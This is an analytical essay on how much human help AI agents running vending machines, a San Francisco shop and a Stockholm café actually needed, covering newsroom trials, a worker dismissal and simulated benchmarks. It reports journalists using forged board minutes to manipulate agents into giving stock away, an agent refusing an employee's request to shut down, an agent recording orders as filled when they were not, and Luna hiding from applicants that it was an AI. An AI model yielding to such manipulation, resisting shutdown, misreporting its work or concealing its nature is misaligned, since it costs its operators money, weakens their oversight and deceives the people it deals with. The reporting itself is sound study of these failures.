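Petersson's claim that humans could hardly do better may be true simply because a small fridge in an office with free snacks nearby can earn only so much. An excellent human manager might not earn much more from it than an average one. Petersson also said that agents do best in simple operations and that the vending business was among the strongest of the company's projects. He made the claim after another six months of work on the machines, so the failures in Anthropic's December report do not disprove it.

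Anthropic relied on humans in the loop for safety when it denied Claudius access to the payment interface. Andon Labs, on its Y Combinator page, calls this kind of safety "a mirage".

Neither company has published a comparison with a person managing one of these office machines under the same conditions. Petersson advised large firms to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of their business alongside the real one and see where it fails. The same method would test his claim about vending machines. A human manager and an agent could each run a fridge in the same building, with the same tools and the same staff to carry the boxes, while someone recorded every time a person had to step in.

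## What happened when newsrooms ran the machines

Nearly everything known about the office shop comes from Anthropic and Andon Labs, which built and ran it. Two newsrooms have since tried similar agents, the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 and Fortune shortly before its conference in June 2026. Journalists choose what to publish about a trial, so they can report a loss that a developer might prefer to leave out. They also did some of the human work, so they could describe it firsthand.

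Neither newsroom was fully independent of the two companies. Anthropic lent the Wall Street Journal its machine, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), and Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Andon Labs installed it at the newspaper's New York headquarters. Neatorama's *Can AI Run a Business?* (2025) suggested that the machine was put there partly for publicity. Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent and then interviewed Petersson about it on stage at its own event. Journalists also have an incentive to focus on failures, since a machine that gives everything away makes a better story than one that sells snacks normally.

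### The Wall Street Journal's three weeks

Claudius began with $1,000, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. It ran the machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Its duties were the same as in Anthropic's office, and customers again paid on the honor system.

The columnist Joanna Stern, whom Neatorama calls "a human assistant," stocked the cabinet and kept the only record of what it held. If she had forgotten to log a box of drinks, Claudius would have had no record that they were available to sell. The newspaper was already paying her salary, so the reported loss probably doesn't include her time.

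Claudius needed a person's approval for every order at first, and later only for purchases above $80. Anthropic does not say who gave the approvals, or whether that person ever refused one.

Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish. The fish may have cost less than $80, but a PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so it needed approval whether Claudius ordered it before or after the rule changed. Someone must have approved buying a games console for a snack machine, unless Claudius got around the rule.

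An owner trying to make money would have refused to approve the console. Whoever approved it may have wanted to see what Claudius would do, which is a good reason in an experiment, but the approval made the financial result worse. Human approval can protect a shop's money only if the approver is trying to do so.

The reporters used the chat to try to persuade Claudius to stop charging for things. They began to succeed within days, and by the end Claudius had given away its whole inventory, Slashdot reports. Restarting the business after such a giveaway means restoring the prices, restocking the shelves and finding the money to do so. Claudius could have changed the prices itself, but the rest required people.

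Accounts of the loss differ. Slashdot's headline put it at "hundreds of dollars", while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, wrote that Claudius ended more than $1,000 in the red. He may have meant that the shop lost a little over $1,000, or that its balance fell to more than $1,000 below zero, which would make the loss more than $2,000 once the starting money is included. Either way, the starting money had run out, so a person or company must have covered the remaining bills. In Anthropic's first trial, Claudius's instructions said it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

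Wilkins also wrote that the disaster forced the team in charge to "pull the plug" after three weeks. But Anthropic described the trial as a chance for reporters to test two versions of its setup, so it may have ended as planned. If people shut the shop down to stop the losses, the shutdown was a takeover, and the losses would have kept growing without it.

### What changed between the two versions

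In the first version, Claudius worked alone on Claude Sonnet 3.7, as in Anthropic's original trial. In the second, Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.5, reported to the manager agent, Seymour Cash, and presumably also had the better tools that Anthropic had added by then.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had developed the second setup in Anthropic's offices, before and during the autumn. Engineers therefore did not design it in response to the failure of the newsroom's first version, although the newsroom did benefit from earlier repairs. Anthropic does not say who made the switch at the newspaper, or whether that person also topped up the balance, refilled the shelves or cleared Claudius's notes. If someone restored the money halfway through, the final balance would show only how the second version did.

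The second version gave goods away too. Stern reported that a colleague forged company documents, including board minutes, and that the two agents eventually accepted them. A human manager would probably have phoned a board member before making everything free, though forged documents might fool a person too.

Anthropic's own machines, running much the same setup, rarely had a losing week as the second phase went on. The software alone can't explain such a large difference. One explanation is that Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, while the reporters had only just started. Blockworks likewise wondered whether the earlier profits had come only from that fatigue.

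The other explanation is that Anthropic's machines had more human help. People there had spent months getting the agents out of trouble with customers, and Anthropic wrote that it handed Claudius over to the reporters in an environment the company did not control. If people stepped in less often at the newspaper, its machine's loss is closer to what the agents would do alone. But Anthropic does not say how often anyone stepped in at either place, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

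### Fortune's last-minute orders

Fortune gave its agent, Vendo, a different job. About 25 editors and reporters asked it to obtain items for people attending the magazine's conference in Scottsdale, Arizona. Fortune called this "running our own vending machine", but Lichtenberg describes a purchasing assistant with a deadline. He reports that the goods arrived in time but gives no prices, sales or profit.

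The staff immediately tried to make Vendo misbehave. It refused to supply firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, and Vendo rejected that too. The agents at the Wall Street Journal had handled forged documents less well, but one letter is a much smaller test than three weeks of pressure. Lichtenberg does not say which model Vendo ran on or whether Andon Labs had added new defenses.

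Refusing everything unusual would also be bad for a shop. Edible insects are an odd but harmless request, and Claudius had been criticized for not accepting a generous offer for an unusual soft drink. Vendo may have been right to refuse the insects for a business conference, but the refusal does not show that it could tell a bad order from a strange one.

A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The refusal would be worrying if the employee had authority over the agent. It was reasonable if the employee was an ordinary customer, who has no right to close a shop. Lichtenberg does not say whether the employee had that authority, or whether Andon Labs could still have stopped the agent by other means.

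Ordinary work caused Vendo more trouble than the tricks did. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when it hadn't got them. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

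Lichtenberg reports Vendo's last-minute purchases without saying what prompted them, so it is unclear whether Vendo recovered by itself. The agent may have checked its notes against its real orders, found the gaps, and corrected a serious mistake without help. It may instead have started ordering only after an editor asked where the goods were, which would mean a person rescued the result.

He also does not say who placed or paid for the orders, who received them in Arizona, or who carried them to attendees. Vendo may have had its own payment card, as Luna did at the San Francisco store, or someone at Andon Labs may have completed the checkouts late at night. Someone must have handled the parcels in Arizona, perhaps staff from the hotel, Fortune or Andon Labs. When an order arrives only just in time, this work can decide whether the trial succeeds, because a parcel left overnight in a hotel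 mailroom would reach the conference too late to be useful.

Fortune was best placed to observe this because its own people took part. Its published account is more useful for learning what Vendo refused than for learning how the goods reached Scottsdale.

### Machines in other offices

By late August 2025, Andon Labs' seven office machines had served more than 500 people and used six language models. Andon Labs reported on the machines together and removed identifying details from its examples, so its report shows the kinds of work that staff did, but not how much they did in any one office.

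Watching the agents was one such job. Andon Labs wrote that its network was still small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. Other AI agents scanned the messages for obvious misbehavior, but they checked only short stretches at a time and often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. Staff also periodically ran a reasoning model over the full records. Having staff read every customer's messages may be affordable with seven machines, but it would be expensive with thousands.

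The agents also depended on staff to answer them. In one office, customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs handled by hand, and the team was slow to respond. After about half an hour, the manager agent was writing to itself about a nuclear apocalypse in its payments and filling its records with useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs cites this as an example of agents escalating their own language, and a sensible manager would have waited or sent a reminder. But the shop also served its customers badly because only staff could make refunds and they were unavailable, which had nothing to do with the agent's judgment.

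A promotion called Happy Hour required a larger intervention. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that it had taken on costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40.

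Someone then asked the agent whether the promotion was financially viable. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and then canceled the Happy Hour orders. Without this correction, the shop would have owed far more than it could ever earn. The correction did not save almost half a million dollars, though, because staff controlled the final purchases and would not have bought the truck. A shop without such a check might have spent the money, or faced customers demanding what it had promised them.

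xAI's machine runs on the company's own model, Grok, and is known as the Grokbox, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs has machines in the offices of both xAI and OpenAI. The staff work at these two sites is poorly documented. Backlund's remarks about approving big purchases applied to the machines in general, and he said that the physical tasks fell to Andon Labs or to some other person who would help restock. Neither he nor Andon Labs' August report says who stocks the Grokbox, how often anyone corrects it, or whether it needs more or less help than the machines running on Claude.

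### How much hostile customers distort the results

Petersson and Backlund disagreed about whether ordinary customers would try to fool an agent as often as employees of AI companies do. Andon Labs' records show that people typically made several attempts a day to trick the agent at every site. Andon Labs acknowledged that this might make the trials less realistic, but accepted it because the attempts gave it free safety testing.

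Some of the tricks have no equivalent in normal trade, and few people buying a snack would bother with them. During one vote that Claudius organized, a man claimed to have heard from Apple's chief executive that all 164,000 of the company's employees supported a particular option, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. The newsroom's loss is even less typical of normal trade, because the reporters had been invited to find the agent's weaknesses and had colleagues to share the free goods with.

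The objection is therefore right that these trials make the agents look less profitable than they would be with ordinary customers. An estimate of how an agent would do in a quiet office should add back some of those losses and subtract the value of human rescues. The adjustment can't be a fixed percentage, because hostile customers caused most of the problems at the Wall Street Journal but seem to have caused few at Fortune, where Vendo refused improper requests but failed to keep track of legitimate ones.

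Agents also made other mistakes without hostile customers. Petersson recalled that one office agent tried to buy five items at about $500 each, but the order failed because it had only around $1,600. It bought three instead and was left with about $100. He did not suggest that anyone had tricked it into spending nearly all its money on one product.

The attacks also helped the companies. Anthropic said that employees who tried to cheat Claudius were helping to find flaws before they caused problems in real businesses. Engineers could then fix those flaws, so a person who lowered the shop's profit in May might help raise it in October. A company would normally have to pay people to test its software this way, but the employees and journalists did it for fun or for a story.

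Andon Labs said it might put more machines in less hostile places if models improve and become aware of their unusual situation. Petersson's idea of a machine whose customers don't know that an AI runs it would prevent most of the tricks. But the AI would also lose some help, because customers who know they are dealing with an AI sometimes warn it about a bad deal. Customers who think the machine is ordinary would probably take the bargain.

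## What workers and visitors saw in a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café

Unlike a vending machine, which needs a person for only a few minutes at a time, a shop or café needs someone there whenever it is open. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, and Andon Café, a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. Both agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired some of them. These workers spent whole shifts under an AI manager, so they saw much more of how it behaved than a customer at an office vending machine could.

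### The lease, the permits and the payroll

Luna could not be a tenant, so Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The rent for the full term totals $270,000, nearly three times the $100,000 that Andon Labs had given Luna. Andon Labs had other income and had promised to pay the rent, so the landlord did not have to rely on an AI for it.

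Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. Andon Market's website wrongly calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title "Owner". Luna told Sherwood News that the store's success "benefits the parent company", and treated whether it should have a share in the business as a philosophical question.

Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and promises them fair wages and full legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's statement that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which the company added "for now".

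This arrangement leaves some office work to people at Andon Labs, who sort out the worker's pay when Luna cancels a shift. bzh.life does not say whether the money comes out of Luna's budget. If it doesn't, canceling a shift looks cheaper to Luna than it is, and Luna has less reason to plan the rota well.

Luna also once approved a schedule that included work on all seven days of a week, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an article by The Decoder. California can require employers to pay extra for a seventh consecutive day of work. Andon Labs would have been liable if the shop had paid the ordinary rate, so someone at the company has to check Luna's schedules against the law or accept the risk.

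Andon Labs also runs Luna's computing systems. Luna told Sherwood News that it used Stripe for payments, Square for the shop's kiosk and Gusto for personnel matters, along with databases and internal tools that the company maintains. A small shopkeeper might use the same three commercial services, but would not normally have engineers to connect them and keep them working.

### What Luna decided and who carried it out

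Luna controlled more of its business than Claudius ever had. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that it designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna also gave painters and other contractors their instructions by phone, left a review afterwards, and applied for credit.

Some of Luna's choices were poor. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on Yelp. Its logo was a moon with a face, but it could not reproduce the face consistently, so the moon on the mural does not match the one on the merchandise.

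Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. The Next Web writes that Luna "put the surplus 999 on the shop floor", but Luna has no body, so if the covers went on sale, an employee must have unpacked and displayed them. Coverage of the shop often describes Luna as doing work that people did at its request.

In a post about the shop, Luna wrote that when a task is physical, "I ask staff or the Board." The Board is apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs who oversee it, so the shop has a second group of helpers besides the paid clerks. Luna did not say how often it asks the Board to lift or move something.

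To find clerks, Luna posted jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It made some of them an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, and Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It thought that saying so in a listing would confuse people and put off good candidates. When one applicant apologized for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Other applicants could have finished the call without learning that their potential boss was an AI.

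Fortune counted two full-time workers, but in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a clerk said he had worked there part-time from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired by August. Either way, the staff was so small that one absence could close the shop.

### A shift under Luna

Luna manages the clerks through Slack, where it gives them tasks, comments on sales and asks for photographs of the shop. It can also view still images from a security camera, but its requests for photographs suggest that the stills don't show everything it needs, and that it relies on the clerks to observe the shop as well as to do physical work.

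Axios visited in April and found a boutique with "mediocre home decor", where the attendants made the space feel human. Luna seems to value this too, since its post partly advertised an employee's knowledge of the neighborhood, inviting people to come in and "talk to Felix about local spots". Luna had not supplied that knowledge and could not easily replace it.

The day after the grand opening, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Petersson called this ironic, because it was the day Luna most needed to be alert. Luna also put too few people on the busy weekend shifts, and changed its plans after discussing them with the team. A new shop manager might well make the same mistake and correct it on the team's advice.

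Clerks were the first to encounter other problems. A visitor who reviewed the shop on iter.ca found that the only soap in the bathroom was in a large refill jug that was awkward to use. Andon Labs had supplied it as a gift, and the visitor guessed that Luna had not realized it was unsuitable. An employee told him that a solution was in progress, but he does not say whether Luna had asked for one. Staff and visitors would notice the problem when they washed their hands, which Luna, as an AI, could not do.

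Luna tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones after seeing an employee, through the camera, using one during a quiet hour. Claw Times, relaying a report by NBC News, quotes Petersson's reaction: "wow, it feels dystopian". The Next Web claims that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt, but by this account nobody prompted the new phone rule. Luna can act on its own on what it sees, but it is much worse at noticing that something has gone on for months.

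The clerk who spoke to Pirate Wires in August did not feel watched. He called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He complained that Luna did not manage the shop profitably.

His description could mean that the shop needed little managing because few customers came, or that the clerks managed it themselves. When a supervisor rarely steps in, clerks still have to decide when to tidy a shelf, how to answer an odd question and what to do about a damaged delivery. They may not think of this as managing, and Luna would have no record of it. One employee's remarks to a visiting reporter aren't enough to establish how much of this the clerks did, but he had worked there since the opening and had little reason to exaggerate how easy his job was.

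### Two mugs

In the best-documented visit, John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy two mugs at the shop in June 2026. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and a clerk who wanted to help could not.

A clerk was in the shop but had no authority to take payment by cash, card, PayPal or Venmo. The two visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Its payment links failed, its instructions contradicted each other, and it sometimes did not reply. The mugs eventually arrived, but they were broken.

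In almost any other shop, the clerk would have sold them the mugs in a minute. Andon Labs had set up the shop so that a sale depended on the agent, which made the trial more informative about Luna but the service much worse. Most of the human help with the office machines made the agent look better than it was, whereas here the rules kept the clerk from giving normal help and made the shop look worse than it would have with an AI manager and an ordinary till.

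The visitors also did some of the work, unpaid. Over two weeks, they followed up on the payment links and sorted out the contradictory instructions. A customer who only wanted a mug would have given up and gone elsewhere, and the shop's accounts would not have recorded the failed purchase.

### The August dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee and said that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had done this before. The company published a detailed account with extracts from Luna's messages, and several outlets based their reports on it.

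Luna had written the rule that the employee broke. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* reports that Luna wrote it after somebody asked whether the shop had any basic workplace rules. Under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to reduced hours or dismissal.

The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and one Sunday, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals, according to TechFeed. One morning the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem, told them not to speed and said the shop would open when they got there. They clocked in at 11:08. The employee had also bought snacks for themselves with the company card, ignored some of Luna's instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

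By then Luna had lost track of its own policy. Andon Labs stepped in and told it to search its memory for the handbook. According to TechFeed, the company also told it to look for the grounds for dismissal, which would have hinted at the answer. Even so, Luna proposed only a verbal warning, saying it could find no earlier formal step on file. It added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting".

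Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the record, concluded that the warnings had not worked and recommended dismissal. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning and two weeks to improve. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna advised that it would be best to do this in a conversation, so a person told the employee.

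The employee kept working for a while after the decision. During one shift they messaged Luna that they were going out and would be back soon. Luna sharply told them to stop and turn around, but the front-door camera already showed an empty shop with the door open and the sign lit. Luna could not lock the door. It reported the incident to the Board as further support for "the separation already greenlit".

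The published accounts disagree on some important points.

| Point | The Next Web | Mint | TechFeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna's model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Warnings before the review | Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training | Luna at first excused each late arrival without a warning | Luna logged six late arrivals; Andon Labs said a written warning existed |
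| Luna's first proposal | Not mentioned | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces Andon Labs' announcement, which names Opus 4.8 as Luna's model. Luna ran on Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, so Andon Labs must have replaced the model in between while keeping the name Luna. The change was a redesign if the company made it because the old model was failing, but not if it simply moved to a newer model when one came out.

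The disagreement about warnings matters more. If Luna had given them, it later forgot both the policy and its own attempts to enforce it. If people at Andon Labs had given them and never told Luna, then its proposal of a verbal warning was reasonable, because it knew of no earlier step. In that case, Andon Labs was correcting a gap in the record that it had created itself. TechFeed says that Andon Labs, in an earlier post, had counted 27 unexcused late arrivals at the shop and the café for which neither agent had given any warning. This makes it a little more likely that people gave the warnings, though Luna could have started giving them later.

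Luna's offer to go further is also a reason for doubt. Claudius tended to agree with whoever was talking to it, and Luna may have done the same, taking Andon Labs' second message as a sign that the company wanted the worker gone. To test how much the recommendation depended on the model, the company replayed the case three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it.

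Terra's refusals suggest that the material did not lead every model to the same answer. Andon Labs later tested GPT-4o, an older model that critics had called too eager to please its users, and it chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. These replays show what models recommend when someone presents the case to them, but not that any model would have opened the case on its own, as Luna had failed to do.

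Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. That is very likely true, and it means that the shop's weakness was leniency. But Andon Labs could also have acted sooner. The founders say that they monitor every interaction at the shop, so they could have seen the late arrivals. By waiting, they learned that Luna would not act without a reminder, but the shop opened late for weeks.

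### "AI boss fires human"

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) has the most lurid headline. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* explains that people prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that Luna "did not independently terminate the person's employment", but its headline suggests the opposite. The Next Web mentioned people's involvement in its own headline.

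Andon Labs started the short version of the story when it announced on social media that "an AI boss has fired a human employee" and that Luna had decided to part ways with the worker. The announcement, as NDTV reproduces it, doesn't mention a reminder or a review. The company's longer post mentions both and admits that Luna needed a nudge to decide. As with the office machines, Andon Labs disclosed the human involvement, but where fewer people would read it.

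Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, conceded that he was giving the company what it wanted by covering the story. He saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. This is too dismissive, since the company published failures that a marketing department would have left out, but the attention was certainly useful to it.

The headlines are partly justified. In many companies a manager recommends a dismissal, the personnel department reviews it and somebody else holds the meeting, and people still say that the manager fired the worker. But that process usually starts with a complaint from the manager. Here the employer went to Luna, told it where to look, and supplied the fact that led it to recommend dismissal. An accurate headline would be "AI recommends dismissal after employer asks it to think again." How much of the decision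 to credit to Luna is harder to say, because that depends on what it would have done without the reminder.

### Hiring a replacement

People overruled Luna entirely in the search for a new clerk, although the search received much less attention than the dismissal. Luna recommended hiring an applicant who had changed jobs often and had other weaknesses, and so did the models in all 21 replays of the case. They treated the many jobs as broad experience.

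Andon Labs then reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee. In 18 of the 21 runs, they called for reference checks before hiring. Luna could not reach any of the people the applicant had named. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended hiring again, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays.

In the end Andon Labs required at least one reference to confirm the applicant's record. None did, so the shop did not hire the applicant. This was a takeover because Luna hadn't changed its opinion and its employer's rule blocked the hire. Nobody knows whether the applicant would have been a good clerk, so we can't be certain the takeover helped the shop.

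Luna was too lenient in both the dismissal and the hiring. It accepted excuses from someone who was always late, and it accepted a weak application. Luna and Mona had also approved all 26 leave requests they received. Employees may like this, but a colleague has to cover the shift or the shop stays shut. Andon Labs' interventions pushed Luna to be stricter. This is some evidence against the worry that an AI manager would be ruthless, although the phone rule shows that it could be harsh over small things.

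### The eggs in Stockholm

The café's baristas make and serve everything, so they find out quickly when Mona has bought the wrong thing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven. The staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

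It took two corrections, and the second came from baristas who knew the oven. An engineer reading Mona's messages from another country might not have known enough to make it. The baristas were also the last check before anyone turned the oven on, much as a person's approval was the last check before Claudius could spend money. Nobody had assigned them this role; they had it because Mona relied on them for physical work.

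Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that the café sold as fresh, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast. Canned tomatoes lasted longer, but the baristas couldn't use them and still call the sandwiches fresh. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strange things Mona had ordered.

The shelf was the staff's own idea. It may have been good for business, since some customers presumably come to see what an AI-run café is like, and a row of unsuitable groceries gives them something to look at. If so, some of the café's takings are due to the baristas finding a use for Mona's mistakes.

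This is Andon Labs' account of what its baristas did, and a company that studies failures has reason to pick the funniest ones. It probably leaves out the dull corrections, such as someone buying a missing carton of milk on the way to work. These would be the most useful to count because they happen every day.

Mona did much of the management. When the café needed a barista, it posted the listings, read the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offers, according to Fortune. Petersson also told Fortune that the café had passed a Swedish labor inspection. An inspection covers the workplace, which people helped set up and keep in order, as well as the manager's decisions, so the pass shows that the café as a whole met the rules.

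### People who had not signed up

The clerks and baristas were paid and soon knew that they worked for an AI. Other people spent time on the trials without having agreed to take part. Willison objected that suppliers and the police had done unpaid work for the Stockholm trial.

The complaint is strongest in the case of the police, because public officials gain nothing from a private company's experiment and any time they spend on it is taken from other people. A supplier who has to answer a confused order may at least get a sale, and dealing with confused customers is a normal part of business.

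A painter whom Luna hired for the San Francisco shop made a related complaint. According to Claw Times, citing NBC News, the painter objected to being put through experiments that "ultimately serve only themselves". The painter finished the work and described it as "painting a weird smiley face on a wall for a chatbot". Luna was paying for the job, but the painter had agreed to decorate a shop and had also ended up as a research subject.

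The applicants Luna interviewed are in a similar position. They prepared for a call and took it, and most got nothing, as happens with any job. But some did not know that the caller was an AI being tested. Luna withheld this on the grounds that people who knew would not apply. If that was right, the trial got these applicants' time only because they had not been told.

The founders' first answer to critics of the shop and the café is that a business with an AI manager can have human staff like any other. Petersson told TIME that AIs will be "bottlenecked by physical labour". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having a human clerk proves the AI is a fraud, but it does not address Willison's objection about the police, who do not work for Mona.

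The second answer is that the purpose is to find the failures. *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (Observer, 2026) quotes the founders as saying they do not want a chain of AI-run shops, but would "rather be the ones running it first" while they watch every interaction.

If other companies are going to put agents in charge of shops, a few wasted hours for suppliers now could save many more later, provided that Andon Labs publishes what goes wrong, and it has published a lot. That is a reason to run the trial, but the trial doesn't require hiding from people that they are dealing with an AI. Andon Labs could have its agents say what they are in the first line of every email and job listing. Some people would then refuse to deal with them, and the number who refused would be a useful result, because a real AI-run business would face the same reluctance.

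As with the office machines, this monitoring is human work. Andon Labs would do it for the research even if Luna never made a mistake, but it also allowed the company to intervene over the employee, the references and the rota.

### The money, and both businesses by the autumn

In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely and hoped better models would help. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in roughly $500 a day to break even, and rent alone would use up about half of that.

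The shop's bank balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186, according to TIME figures that NDTV repeats. Rent at $7,500 a month would account for $37,500 of that. If the rent came out of this account, sales must have covered nearly all of the wages, stock and decoration. That seems unlikely for a shop with so few customers, so Andon Labs may have paid some of the bills.

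The shop had made sales by August but no profit, and Andon Labs told reporters that it had never expected one. Luna faced harder conditions than Claudius, which ran office fridges with no reported rent and customers a few steps away. Luna had to draw people in from the street in an expensive district and pay wages whether or not anyone came, and many human shopkeepers would have lost money there too.

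The latest report on the shop is from mid-September 2026. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an account by the local news site SFGate, sums up the visit in its headline as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". The shop was still open, with more than two years left on its lease. Pirate Wires still listed the café among Andon Labs' experiments in August.

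## Simulated shops where nobody steps in

People stepped in at every real machine, shop and café, so none of those trials shows what an agent would earn without help. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business in which no person intervenes once a run starts. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) described the first version in February 2025, a few weeks before Claudius took over the fridge in Anthropic's office.

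### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one machine. It can email suppliers, search the web, check its balance and see what is in storage. Each action moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent goes bankrupt by failing to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The final score is the agent's cash, plus any money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

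Software simulates the suppliers. When the agent emails a real wholesaler's address, the program looks up facts about that company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply. To buy anything, the agent must send product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later.

The simulation uses a formula in place of real customers. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a figure for how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program adjusts these for the weekday, month, weather and variety of stock, adds some randomness and calculates the day's sales. The simulated customers can't request unusual products, such as a tungsten cube, or forge documents, such as board minutes.

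### Restocking as a software call

To cover the physical work, Backlund and Petersson gave the agent a sub-agent, a second AI program that takes instructions from the first. It represents the people or robots who would fill a real machine. A restock goes like this:

1. An order arrives. The program adds the units to the storage inventory and emails the agent.
2. The agent writes an instruction to the sub-agent, such as to put 20 cans of cola in the machine.
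3. The sub-agent calls a stocking tool, and the program moves 20 cans from the storage list to the machine's list.
4. The clock moves forward by the amount of time set for the tool.
5. The agent can ask the sub-agent what it did.

The job is only to change two numbers. Nobody has to find a parcel in a mailroom, and nobody can open the shop 68 minutes late or forget to log a box of drinks. The sub-agent answers questions and reports an error if the goods are not in storage. It might describe its work wrongly, but the program's count would still be right. The baristas in Stockholm objected when Mona suggested putting eggs in the oven, but the sub-agent has no reason to object to a foolish order.

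Backlund and Petersson list no charge for the sub-agent's labor, whereas Andon Labs may charge the agents at its real machines a fee for restocking.

Robots could not yet do the job as dependably. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack. Whenever they succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers.

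A simulation can at least charge the agent for human labor. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan to start. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, staff visit machines only on working days, and each visit costs 35 yuan. Visiting every machine in one day costs 700 yuan, almost nine times the machines' combined daily rent. The starting money would pay for only 57 such days.

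Four of the five agents that Shi and colleagues tested did worse than a simple program that manages stock by fixed rules. The cost of visits means that an agent can no longer restock as often as it likes, but this can't be the whole reason, because products in this simulation also expire and the agent has to divide stock among very different sites.

### Which kinds of help disappear

The table shows how the original Vending-Bench treats each kind of human help.

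| Kind of help | In the simulation | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical work | Replaced with software and supplied free | The sub-agent stocks the machine and collects cash |
| Stand-in | Replaced with software | GPT-4o writes as the suppliers |
| Approval | Removed | Orders take effect without a check |
| Correction | Removed | An automatic message tells an idle agent to continue, but not what it got wrong |
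| Takeover | Removed | Nobody reverses the agent's decisions |
| Reset | Removed during a run, supplied free between runs | Every run starts with fresh money |
| Redesign | Removed during a run, remains between runs | Engineers can study failures and change the tools |
| Legal cover | Supplied free | The agent starts with a site and an account, and needs no lease or permit |

No human therefore rescues the agent during a simulated run, but its profit still depends on physical work being done perfectly and on the engineers who built its tools. Andon Labs also redesigned the simulation, and its page for the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists better note-taking, a reminder system and clearer scoring rules among the improvements.

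### An order that had not arrived

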